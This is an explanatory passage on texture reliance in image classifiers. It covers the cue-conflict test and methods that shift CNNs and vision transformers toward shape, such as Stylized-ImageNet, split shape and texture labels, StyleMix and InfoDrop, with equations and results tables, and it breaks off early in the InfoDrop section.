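# Labels, losses and network designs that reduce texture reliance in image classifiers

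## What is texture reliance, and what does style-transfer training cost?

Texture reliance is the tendency of an image classifier to recognise an object by its surface pattern where a person would use its outline. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Researchers commonly train these networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They judge the networks by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test photographs classified correctly. Top-1 accuracy requires the right class to be the most probable one, while top-5 accuracy requires it only to be among the five most probable. Accuracy without either label means top-1.

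Texture is the local, repeating surface pattern of an image region, such as fur or lemon peel. Shape is an object's outline and the spatial arrangement of its parts. In most photographs, both match the same class. A cat's outline contains cat fur, for example, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the classifier used.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by making a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still see a cat in it. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, assigned 81.4% of its probability to Indian elephant for a close-up of elephant skin, and 71.1% to tabby cat for the untouched photograph of the cat. For the combined picture, it assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

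The difference matters in practice because noise, rain and snow easily corrupt local texture, while an object's shape stays fairly stable. Geirhos and colleagues suggest this helps explain why people cope with degraded images so much better than networks do. The difference also matters to vision scientists, who use these networks as models of human object recognition.

### Convolutions, receptive fields and attention

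ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN) with 50 layers. A CNN slides small windows of weights, called kernels and often three pixels by three, across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the values under the window and sums the products. The result is a map of where each kernel's pattern appears in the image. The network learns the weights, and therefore the patterns, during training. Later layers repeat the operation on the maps from earlier ones. A ResNet then averages each of its last maps over all positions and converts the averages into class scores. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, whose layers learn adjustments to their input instead of computing a wholly new output. This made networks of up to 152 layers practical to train.

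A unit's receptive field is the area of the input image that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), by Araujo, Norris and Sim, shows how to calculate the field's size by starting from a single output unit and working back through the layers. If the field covers *r* positions in a layer's output, it covers *s*·*r* + (*k* − *s*) positions in that layer's input, where *k* is the kernel width and *s* is the stride, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Two layers with kernels of width three and a stride of one therefore give a field five pixels wide. Larger strides make the field grow much faster. Araujo and colleagues' *receptive field* software library lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the 224-pixel images that the network usually receives.

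ResNet-50's theoretical receptive field is large enough to take in whole outlines, but most of that field has little influence on a unit's output. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured how strongly a unit's output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. The influence follows roughly a bell curve, highest at the centre, because central pixels reach the unit along many more paths through the layers than outer pixels do. In the paper's analysis of *n* stacked layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to *n*, but the effective field grows only in proportion to √*n*. A ResNet's shortcut connections make the effective field even smaller.

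Small patches of an image are enough to classify most of ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, altered ResNet-50 so that its units depend on patches only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. The resulting BagNets score each patch separately and average the scores, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the answer. They reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches they reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. These results suggest that training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape. CNNs can learn it, however. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, on training images whose shape and texture conflict, CNNs learn to classify by shape at least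 as easily as by texture.

Vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, lack the CNN's built-in bias toward neighbouring pixels. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. In every layer, self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, so information can cross the whole image from the first layer on. The network makes its prediction from the final state of the class token. Vision transformers need a lot of training data because they have to learn from scratch how positions relate to one another. When Dosovitskiy and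 colleagues trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size.

### The cue-conflict test

The cat with elephant skin is a cue-conflict image, meaning its shape comes from one class and its texture from another. Geirhos and colleagues first tested simpler images and found that networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and even worse on line drawings of edges. But the networks were trained on photographs, so they may have failed because line drawings were unfamiliar as much as because they couldn't recognize shapes. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

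They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and clock, and 48 images of textures, three per category. Animal textures were patches of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they used images of many copies of the same object, such as bottles side by side, reasoning that a repeated object becomes a texture. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the texture and colours of another, to make five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total. The analysis left out the 80 images that pair a category with itself, because their shape and texture do not conflict.

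Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them to choose the object they saw and told them there was no right or wrong answer. The networks received the same images, and the researchers mapped the networks' ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

The shape-bias score summarises the answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it out as

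$$\text{shape-bias score} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where *N*<sub>shape</sub> is the number of images answered with the shape class and *N*<sub>texture</sub> the number answered with the texture class. Answers that match neither class drop out. A network that named the shape class on 100 images, the texture class on 300 and something else on the remaining 800 would score 25%, exactly like one that named the shape class on 300 and the texture class on 900.

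People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that counted, while ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1% and the texture in the rest. The other three networks also favoured texture, with VGG-16 choosing the shape in 17.2% of these answers, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. When Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, that group still showed a substantial shape bias.

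Later measurements show a similar texture preference in ResNet-50 and a weaker one in transformers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 22.3% for ResNet-50 and 45.4% for a "Base" vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The transformer had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) introduces a new set of conflict images, such as cars with keyboard textures, and reports that standard vision encoders still mostly follow the texture. Models that join an image network to a language model lean more towards shape than the image network alone, according to earlier work cited in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026). Critics of the test include Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), who argue in *ImageNet-trained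 CNNs are not biased towards texture* that its textures contain pieces of contour and spill into the background.

### Repainting ImageNet

If classifiers can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture, one remedy is to make texture uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) by using style transfer to give every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, while keeping the original label.

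The repainting uses AdaIN, short for adaptive instance normalization, which Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, devised as a fast form of style transfer. Both the photograph and the painting pass through the first layers of a fixed CNN, which produces a stack of feature maps, or channels, for each. AdaIN then adjusts every channel *x* of the photograph to the statistics of the matching channel *y* of the painting:

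$$x_{\text{new}} = \mu_y + \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,(x - \mu_x)$$

Here μ is the average of a channel over all positions, σ is its standard deviation, and the subscript shows which of the two channels is meant. If a channel responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, a painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and the adjustment gives the photograph's channel the same average. The channel stays relatively strong or weak in the same places as in the original photograph, which preserves the layout of the scene. A second network, the decoder, turns the adjusted maps back into a picture. A setting α controls the strength of the restyling, from 0 (the original photograph) to 1 (full restyling), and Stylized-ImageNet uses 1.

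Speed was one reason for choosing AdaIN. Huang and Belongie timed it at 0.018 seconds for a 256-pixel image, against 14.17 seconds for the older method, which refines each image step by step. At those rates, 1.3 million images take about six and a half hours with AdaIN and some seven months with the older method. Geirhos and colleagues made the cue-conflict test images with the slower method. They wanted training and testing to use different methods so that a network could not score well merely by learning the quirks of a single algorithm.

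Stylized-ImageNet repaints each photograph in the style of a painting chosen without regard to the photograph's class, so texture no longer helps predict the label. The object's outline stays mostly intact and still does. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The full ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Small patches are therefore no longer enough, and a network has to combine information across longer distances. Training ResNet-50 on the stylized images raised its shape-bias score from 22% to 81%.

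### What the repainting costs

The same paper compares four ways of training ResNet-50, all tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It also reports their mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) on ImageNet-C, a test set of blurred, noisy and weather-altered images.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Change from ordinary training, in points | Top-5 accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
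| Ordinary only | 76.13% | – | 92.86% | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 60.18% | −15.95 | 82.62% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | −1.54 | 92.14% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then fine-tuning on ordinary | 76.72% | +0.59 | 93.28% | 73.8 |

Training on stylized images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by almost 16 points. Mixing in ordinary photographs reduces the drop to 1.5 points, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs removes it. The common complaint that style-transfer training damages clean accuracy therefore applies to training on stylized images alone, but not to the recipe that includes the final round.

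The 16-point loss probably has more than one cause. The network has learned to disregard texture, which is a useful clue in real photographs. It is also tested on photographs after stylized training that included none, and that change alone would probably lower accuracy. The network was not trained only on stylized images, however. Geirhos and colleagues started their stylized runs from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet because they found that this worked better than starting from scratch.

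The 0.59-point gain from the last recipe also calls for some caution. That network started from ImageNet weights, then trained for 45 epochs on the doubled dataset and another 60 on the ordinary photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 it was compared with had none of this additional training, so it is safer to read the result as no loss than as an improvement.

Training on the mixed images lowered the corruption error by 7.4 points, but fine-tuning reduced that improvement to 2.9 points. Fine-tuning did improve object detection. When Geirhos and colleagues used each network as the basis of a detector on the Pascal VOC dataset, mean average precision was 70.7% for the ordinary network, 74.0% for the mixed one and 75.1% for the fine-tuned one. The 81% shape-bias score is for the network trained on stylized images alone, not for either of the two that kept their accuracy.

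Some wider evidence suggests a tension between shape bias and clean accuracy. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found that, across a large set of ResNet-50 models, ImageNet accuracy fell steadily as the shape-bias score rose. The study describes this only as a correlation, but the result raises the question of whether a strongly shape-biased network can do well on ImageNet without extra data.

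### Where else one can intervene

Stylized-ImageNet changes only the training images. Other methods change a different part of training, without replacing the dataset. One can change the labels so that a picture with two conflicting cues has two correct answers. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, can include a penalty for predictions that local patches alone would support. One can also switch off some of the network's activations during training, choosing those from repetitive regions more often. Other work changes the architecture, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026). Finally, a network can learn to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, a second network that already favours shape.

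In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) change the labels but still use style transfer. They make extra training images with AdaIN, taking the texture from another labelled ImageNet photograph instead of a painting. The texture therefore has its own class, and they divide the label between that class and the class of the shape, so the network gets credit for recognising the texture as well as the shape.

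## What happens when a style-mixed image gets both a shape label and a texture label?

Li and colleagues arrived at the split label by first training two networks, one biased toward shape and the other toward texture. They made cue-conflict images from pairs of ImageNet photographs, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. They trained the first network to label that picture "chimpanzee" and the second to label it "lemon". Both networks were trained on the same kind of images, so the difference in which cue they relied on came from the labels alone.

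The two networks were good at different classes. The network with shape labels did well on obelisks, which have a distinctive outline, and badly on fur coats, whose outline is much like that of other garments. The network with texture labels did well on brain coral but badly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry varied advertisements. The shape network classified one photograph of a fur coat as "poncho", and the texture network classified it as "Egyptian cat". Some pairs of classes are also hard to tell apart without a particular cue, such as texture for lemons and oranges, or shape for lions and tabby cats. Li and colleagues concluded that a network should learn both cues, so they put both classes into the label.

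### How the training works

For each cue-conflict image, the procedure draws two photographs at random from the training set, one for shape and one for texture. AdaIN restyles the shape photograph with the channel statistics of the texture photograph at strength α = 0.5, halfway between the original and a full restyling. The procedure makes these images during training, so each photograph is paired with a new one each time it is used, whereas Stylized-ImageNet pairs each photograph with one fixed painting. The network trains on equal numbers of clean photographs and cue-conflict images.

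The label of a cue-conflict image is

$$\tilde{y} = \gamma\, y_s + (1-\gamma)\, y_t$$

where *y*<sub>s</sub> is the label of the shape photograph and *y*<sub>t</sub> the label of the texture photograph. Each is a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Li and colleagues set γ to 0.8, so the label of the lemon-textured chimpanzee is 0.8 chimpanzee and 0.2 lemon. With γ = 1 the label names only the shape class, and with γ = 0 only the texture class.

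The texture has to come from a labelled photograph because a painting belongs to none of the 1,000 classes and so would have no texture label, *y*<sub>t</sub>. Unlike in Stylized-ImageNet, the texture here carries information about an object, but not the object that supplies the shape.

The shape and texture labels only roughly match the cues in the image. AdaIN uses channel averages over the whole photograph, so the "lemon" texture includes the texture of any bowl or tablecloth around the lemons. When style transfer is applied at half strength, the chimpanzee also keeps some of its own fur texture, so the 0.8 weight on the chimpanzee label rewards the network for recognising that remaining texture as well as the shape.

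A worked example shows how the second label changes learning. Suppose the network gives the picture a probability of 0.6 for chimpanzee, 0.3 for lemon and 0.1 for everything else. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, adds up −ln *p* for each class in the label, weighted by that class's share:

- With the shape label only, the loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.
- With the split label, the loss is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.41 + 0.24 = 0.65.

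The split-label loss can never fall below 0.50, which it reaches when the network predicts exactly 0.8 and 0.2, while the shape-only loss can fall to zero. The higher number therefore does not mean a worse prediction. The gradient is more informative than the loss value. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the label's share.

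| Class | Prediction | Gradient with shape label only | Gradient with split label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Lemon | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| All others together | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. With the shape-only label, it pushes the lemon logit down in proportion to 0.3, and it continues to push as long as the network gives lemon any probability. With the split label, the push is a third as strong and stops once the lemon probability falls to 0.2. If the lemon probability were only 0.1, training with the split label would raise it.

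The last part of the method is a second set of batch normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, a standard step in a ResNet, rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, and keeps running averages of these statistics for use at test time. AdaIN changes the means and standard deviations of channels, so statistics computed over a mixture of clean and restyled images probably suit neither group well. Li and colleagues therefore send the clean photographs through the main normalisation layers and the cue-conflict images through auxiliary ones. The two groups share all other weights. This design comes from earlier work that trained networks on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to cause a mistake. At test time the network uses only the main normalisation layers, whose statistics come only from clean photographs.

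### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Li and colleagues trained three ResNets in five ways. One was ordinary training for twice as many epochs, to match debiased training, which processes twice as many images per epoch. The shape-only, texture-only and debiased networks all trained on the same mixture of clean and cue-conflict images, with the same separate normalisation, and differed only in their labels.

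| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, double length | Shape label only | Texture label only | Split label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% | 75.3% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.4% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.6% | 79.1% | 78.6% | 78.1% | 79.8% |

The split label gave the best result for every network. Its gain over ordinary training is 0.5 points for ResNet-50, 0.9 for ResNet-101 and 1.2 for ResNet-152, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence that the method works better for larger networks. However, part of the ResNet-152 gain comes from longer training. Compared with the double-length runs, the gains are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points, which is only weak evidence that the benefit grows with network size.

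These differences are small. With 50,000 validation images, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and two training runs of the same network also differ a little by chance. The ResNet-50 result alone would be weak evidence, but the split label beat the shape-only label on all three networks, by 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 points, which is more convincing.

The method also appears to help a vision transformer. Tripathi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) applied it to ViT-S, a small transformer, in *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization*, and accuracy rose from 74.6% to 76.4%. They fine-tuned their transformers from pretrained weights for 20,000 steps, so some of this gain may come from the extra training. They did not try the method on larger transformers because doing so would have taken too much computation.

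### Which ingredient protects accuracy?

Debiased training reached 76.9% with ResNet-50, while training on Stylized-ImageNet alone reached about 60%. The two recipes differ in several ways besides the second label, so the label may not explain the whole gap. The table below lists both recipes and the intermediate ones. The last column compares each network with the ordinary ResNet-50 reported in the same paper.

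| Training of ResNet-50 | Source of texture | Clean images too? | Separate normalisation? | AdaIN strength | Label | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, stylized only | Paintings | No | No | 1 | Shape | −15.95 |
| Geirhos and colleagues, both together | Paintings | Yes | No | 1 | Shape | −1.54 |
| StyleAugment | Photographs | Yes | No | 1 | Shape | −2.3 |
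| Li and colleagues, shape label only | Photographs | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Shape | −0.2 |
| Li and colleagues, split label | Photographs | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | Both | +0.5 |

Adding clean photographs accounts for about 14 of the 16 points of difference. The first experiments by Li and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained a shape-labelled ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset, using what they describe simply as cue-conflict images. It reached 73.9% top-5 accuracy, against 88.2% for ordinary training. This 14-point loss almost vanished in the later experiments, which mixed in clean photographs and normalised them separately.

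The StyleAugment row comes from Chun and Park (2021). They also take textures from other photographs in the batch, but they label each image with its shape class only and pass clean and restyled images through the same normalisation layers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.8%, and ResNet-18's from 69.8% to 68.3%, so replacing paintings with photographs is not enough to prevent a loss. The comparison with Li and colleagues' shape-only network suggests that separate normalisation, the gentler restyling or both add a point or two. The comparison is imprecise because Chun and Park also left out the usual random changes to colour and lighting, which their baseline had. They blame the drop on this omission and on AdaIN's image quality.

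The second label adds the last 0.7 points, but even this gain may not come entirely from learning texture. A split label is also a softer target than a single-class label, and soft targets often improve accuracy by themselves because they discourage overconfident predictions. Giving the 0.2 to a random class instead of the texture class could separate the two effects, but none of the five kinds of training above does this.

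Chun and Park tested the texture label separately on ImageNet-9, a smaller dataset that groups ImageNet images into nine broad classes. Adding the texture class to the label raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.8% to 94.2%, a gain of about eight of the 2,100 test images. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 65.3% to 62.0%, while accuracy on images with the centre blacked out rose from 73.0% to 76.0%. Chun and Park suspect that texture labels encourage the network to use cues other than the object.

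A network can also keep its accuracy without a texture label. Tripathi and colleagues lay the edges of one photograph over another that they have cut into four pieces and shuffled. The only label is the class of the photograph that supplied the edges. Half of each batch is clean photographs, and the ResNets again have auxiliary normalisation layers. This training, called ELEAS, reached 77.1% accuracy on ResNet-50, slightly above Li and colleagues' method. It did slightly worse than their method on ResNet-101 (78.6% against 78.8%) and clearly worse on ResNet-152 (79.0% against 79.7%). On ViT-S it reached 80.6%, over four points more than the split label.

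### Corruptions, hard photographs and attacks

Li and colleagues compared ordinary and debiased training on four harder tests. The first, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that other classifiers got wrong. The second is ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, and the third uses stylized versions of the validation photographs. The fourth is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the loss. They limited each change to 16 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

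| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 2.0% → 3.5% | 5.6% → 9.1% | 7.4% → 12.6% |
| ImageNet-C, mCE | 75.0 → 67.5 | 69.8 → 62.2 | 67.2 → 58.9 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 7.4% → 17.4% | 9.9% → 22.0% | 11.3% → 22.4% |
| Under FGSM attack, accuracy | 17.1% → 27.4% | 23.1% → 34.4% | 25.2% → 39.6% |

These gains are much larger than the gains in clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 corruption error fell by 7.5 points, almost the same drop as Geirhos and colleagues got by mixing stylized and ordinary photographs, but their clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while here it rose. The FGSM result is limited evidence of robustness because FGSM takes a single step, and networks that withstand it often fail against attacks that take many small ones.

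The table also doesn't show how much the second label contributes, because it compares debiased networks only with ordinary ones. Training on restyled images with shape labels alone might have produced most of the improvement. Chun and Park's result on ImageNet-9 suggests that, for corruptions, shape labels alone might even have produced a larger improvement than both labels together.

Li and colleagues also compared their ResNet-50 with three other methods. Training on Stylized-ImageNet alone reached 56.2% accuracy on stylized images but only 5.6% under FGSM. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut the corruption error to 53.6, compared with 67.5 for debiased training, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The third method combines *CutMix*, described below, with a method from *On Feature Normalization and Data Augmentation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) that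 swaps the means and standard deviations of features between images inside the network. It had the best clean accuracy, 79.0%, but reached only 5.0% on stylized images. Debiased training did not have the best result on any of the five measures, but it was the only method that clearly improved on ordinary training on all of them.

The comparison with Stylized-ImageNet, in which debiased training leads by 16.7 points of clean accuracy, uses the weakest version of that method. When Stylized-ImageNet training ends with a round on ordinary photographs, the lead shrinks to about 0.2 points, though debiased training still has a corruption error 6.3 points lower.

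### Does the network learn both cues?

Li and colleagues tested their ResNet-50s on two datasets that favour shape and two that favour texture. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions. Kylberg Texture contains close-ups of surfaces, and Flickr Material contains photographs sorted by material. Kylberg's classes do not match ImageNet's, so for that dataset they retrained only the last layer, for five epochs.

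| Test set | Ordinary | Texture label only | Shape label only | Split label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.8% | 24.3% | 27.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 36.7% | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| Kylberg Texture | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Flickr Material | 74.6% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 75.8% |

On sketches and renditions, the split-label network did as well as the shape-only network, so giving a fifth of the label to texture did not make it worse at recognizing shape. Kylberg Texture is too easy to separate the networks well, since they all scored above 99%. On Flickr Material, a more useful test, the split-label network scored 2.5 points higher than the shape-only network and 3.4 points lower than the texture-only network, so it did learn something about texture from that fifth of the label.

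These tests measure what a network can recognise when one cue is missing or unhelpful, not which cue it follows when the two disagree. Tripathi and colleagues also ran the debiased networks on the standard cue-conflict images and counted how many images the networks assigned to the shape class. The share rose from 18.2% to 21.4% for ResNet-50 and from 23.0% to 31.7% for ViT-S. These are shares of all the images, so they aren't shape-bias scores, but they suggest a modest shift. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet alone move much further toward shape.

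A modest shift would also help explain why clean accuracy holds up. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* tested 48 ResNet-50 models, including Li and colleagues', and found that accuracy falls as the shape-bias score rises, with no marked exceptions. Debiased training therefore does not seem to have produced a strongly shape-biased network with unusually high accuracy. It makes ResNet-50 better at using shape, as the sketch results show, but the network still tends to follow texture when the two conflict.

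### How much weight should texture get?

Li and colleagues chose γ = 0.8 by trying different values on ImageNet-200 with a ResNet-18, then repeated the search on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50. In the second search, accuracy rose steadily as γ increased from 0, peaked at 77.0% with γ = 0.7, and then fell steadily. Every value between 0.5 and 0.9 did better than ordinary training, so the method does not need a precise choice of γ. Labels that name only the texture class lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 for labels that name only the shape class. One likely reason is that the shape photograph keeps half its own appearance under AdaIN at strength 0.5, so its class is usually easier to see.

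A single value of γ applies to all classes, although the early experiments showed that recognizing obelisks and brain coral requires different cues. *Shape Biased CNNs Are Not Always Superior in Out of Distribution Robustness* (2024) finds that shape helps much less in distinguishing animals than in distinguishing manufactured objects. Texture-biased networks also did better than shape-biased ones on some corruptions that distort outlines, such as several kinds of blur. The paper proposes Shape-Texture Adaptive Recombination, which keeps shape, texture and debiased features and weights them separately for each image.

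Debiased training also improves results when combined with other ways of mixing images. Mixup averages two photographs pixel by pixel and averages their labels in the same proportion. *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and splits the label by area. Li and colleagues added debiased training to each of these on ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of the ResNet. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 80.5% with Mixup and from 80.5% to 81.2% with CutMix. With CutMix, corruption error also fell by 5.9 points, and accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet rose by 7.5 points. Mixup and CutMix already use soft labels, so these gains are some evidence that style-mixed images do more than soften the labels.

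The method needed changes to work for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Li and colleagues cut the texture object out of its background so that only the object's surface supplied the texture. They applied the texture label to the whole image because the restyling covers all of it. They also reduced the AdaIN strength to 0.2, to keep object boundaries sharp, and raised γ to 0.95. A DeepLabv3 network built on ResNet-101 reached 77.6% on the Pascal VOC dataset, measured by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. That is 1.1 points above ordinary training, whereas training for twice as long added only 0.2 points.

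### Mixing content and style in separate proportions

Hong, Choi and Kim (2021), in *StyleMix*, developed a more general version of the same idea. They treat an image as a combination of content, roughly its shapes and layout, and style, roughly its textures and colours. Their method mixes both between two photographs, in separate proportions. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 1: *r*<sub>c</sub>, the share of the content that comes from the first photograph, and *r*<sub>s</sub>, the share of the style. AdaIN produces the features of each photograph in the other's style, and a decoder turns a weighted mixture of the original and restyled features into a picture. The supplement to *StyleMix* gives the label in three steps:

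$$y_c = r_c\,y_1 + (1-r_c)\,y_2 \qquad y_s = r_s\,y_1 + (1-r_s)\,y_2 \qquad y = r\,y_c + (1-r)\,y_s$$

Here *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the labels of the two photographs, and *r* sets the weight of content relative to style. If all the content comes from the first photograph and all the style from the second, then *r*<sub>c</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>s</sub> = 0, and the label becomes *r* *y*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*) *y*<sub>2</sub>. This is Li and colleagues' formula with *r* in place of γ. Apart from the weaker restyling, their cue-conflict images are a special case of StyleMix.

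Hong and colleagues combined style mixing with cut-and-paste mixing in a method called StyleCutMix. Its automatic version restyles less when the two photographs' classes look very different, since such pairs tend to produce messy pictures. The accuracies below are calculated from the supplement's error rates for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

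| Training of ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.04% | 77.63% |
| StyleMix | 94.17% | 76.72% |
| CutMix | 95.60% | 80.33% |
| StyleCutMix | 95.59% | 82.41% |
| StyleCutMix, automatic | 95.93% | 82.79% |

StyleMix, which mixes content and style without cutting, changed accuracy little, raising it by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and lowering it by 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Combining it with CutMix, as StyleCutMix, was more useful. This added about two points to CutMix's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but almost nothing on CIFAR-10 unless the amount of restyling was set automatically. Robustness followed a similar pattern. Under an attack of four small steps on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 35.6% for ordinary training, 30.3% for StyleMix, 48.0% for CutMix and 52.0% for StyleCutMix. On ImageNet, Hong and colleagues describe StyleMix's accuracy as comparable to that of the best mixing methods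 of the time.

### A separate class for each combination

In *Shape Prior is Not All You Need*, Chung and Park (2022) make a separate class for every pairing of shape and texture, rather than dividing one label between two classes. They call this granular labelling. (They are not the Chun and Park of *StyleAugment*.) They restyled CIFAR-10 in one artistic style and added the restyled pictures to the originals. Trucks, which would share one class under ordinary shape labels, are split into "natural truck" and "artistic truck", and doing this for every object makes 20 classes. Merging the two truck classes after the network has made its prediction gives an answer about shape.

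They repeated the experiment with three artistic styles. The texture task was to tell natural pictures from artistic ones.

| Artistic style | Shape accuracy, shape labels | Shape accuracy, granular labels | Texture accuracy, texture labels | Texture accuracy, granular labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic Realism | 77.51% | 78.35% | 96.11% | 98.57% |
| Rococo | 78.51% | 78.58% | 96.21% | 99.00% |
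| Neoplasticism | 69.90% | 73.37% | 98.37% | 99.33% |

Granular labels improved shape accuracy in all three cases, though the gains ranged from 0.1 to 3.5 points. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that a network can learn about texture without getting worse at shape. The result is only indirect evidence about clean accuracy, because the test images include the restyled pictures. "Texture" also has a different meaning here. It refers to whether a picture looks like a photograph or a painting, rather than which object its surface comes from.

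Chung and Park also argue that granular labels balance the two biases, but their measurements give this little support. Their score compares a network's features for pairs of images that are alike in shape or alike in texture. In all three cases, the gap between the shape and texture scores under granular labels fell between the gaps for the other two kinds of labels, so it was never the smallest. In two of the three cases, the networks trained on shape labels scored much higher for texture than for shape, which raises doubts about the score.

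Granular labels had mixed effects on recognising that an image belongs to none of the training classes. They did best in all six comparisons that used restyled images of unfamiliar objects. With unaltered images, shape labels did better in four of six comparisons. Chung and Park suggest that a network trained on the finer classes fits its training images too closely, which would make it less reliable on images from elsewhere.

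## How does dropping repetitive patches push a network toward shape?

Most of the methods described so far use style transfer to make their training images. Informative Dropout, or InfoDrop, from Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020), instead keeps the ordinary photographs and labels and changes what happens inside the network.

InfoDrop is a variant of dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting. Ordinary dropout sets each activation to zero with the same probability at each training step, so the network learns not to depend heavily on a few of them. InfoDrop raises that probability for activations from repetitive patches, so the network should learn to depend less on those patches.

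### From repetition to a drop probability

A patch of fur usually looks much like the fur beside it, while a corner or the tip of an ear looks different from its surroundings. To measure this difference, Shi and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on eye movements, which found that people tend to look at regions that are surprising given what is around them. The measure is called self-information:

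$$I(p) = -\log q(p)$$

Here *q*(*p*) is the probability of finding patch *p*, given the patches around it. A patch that fits its surroundings is probable, so its self-information is low.

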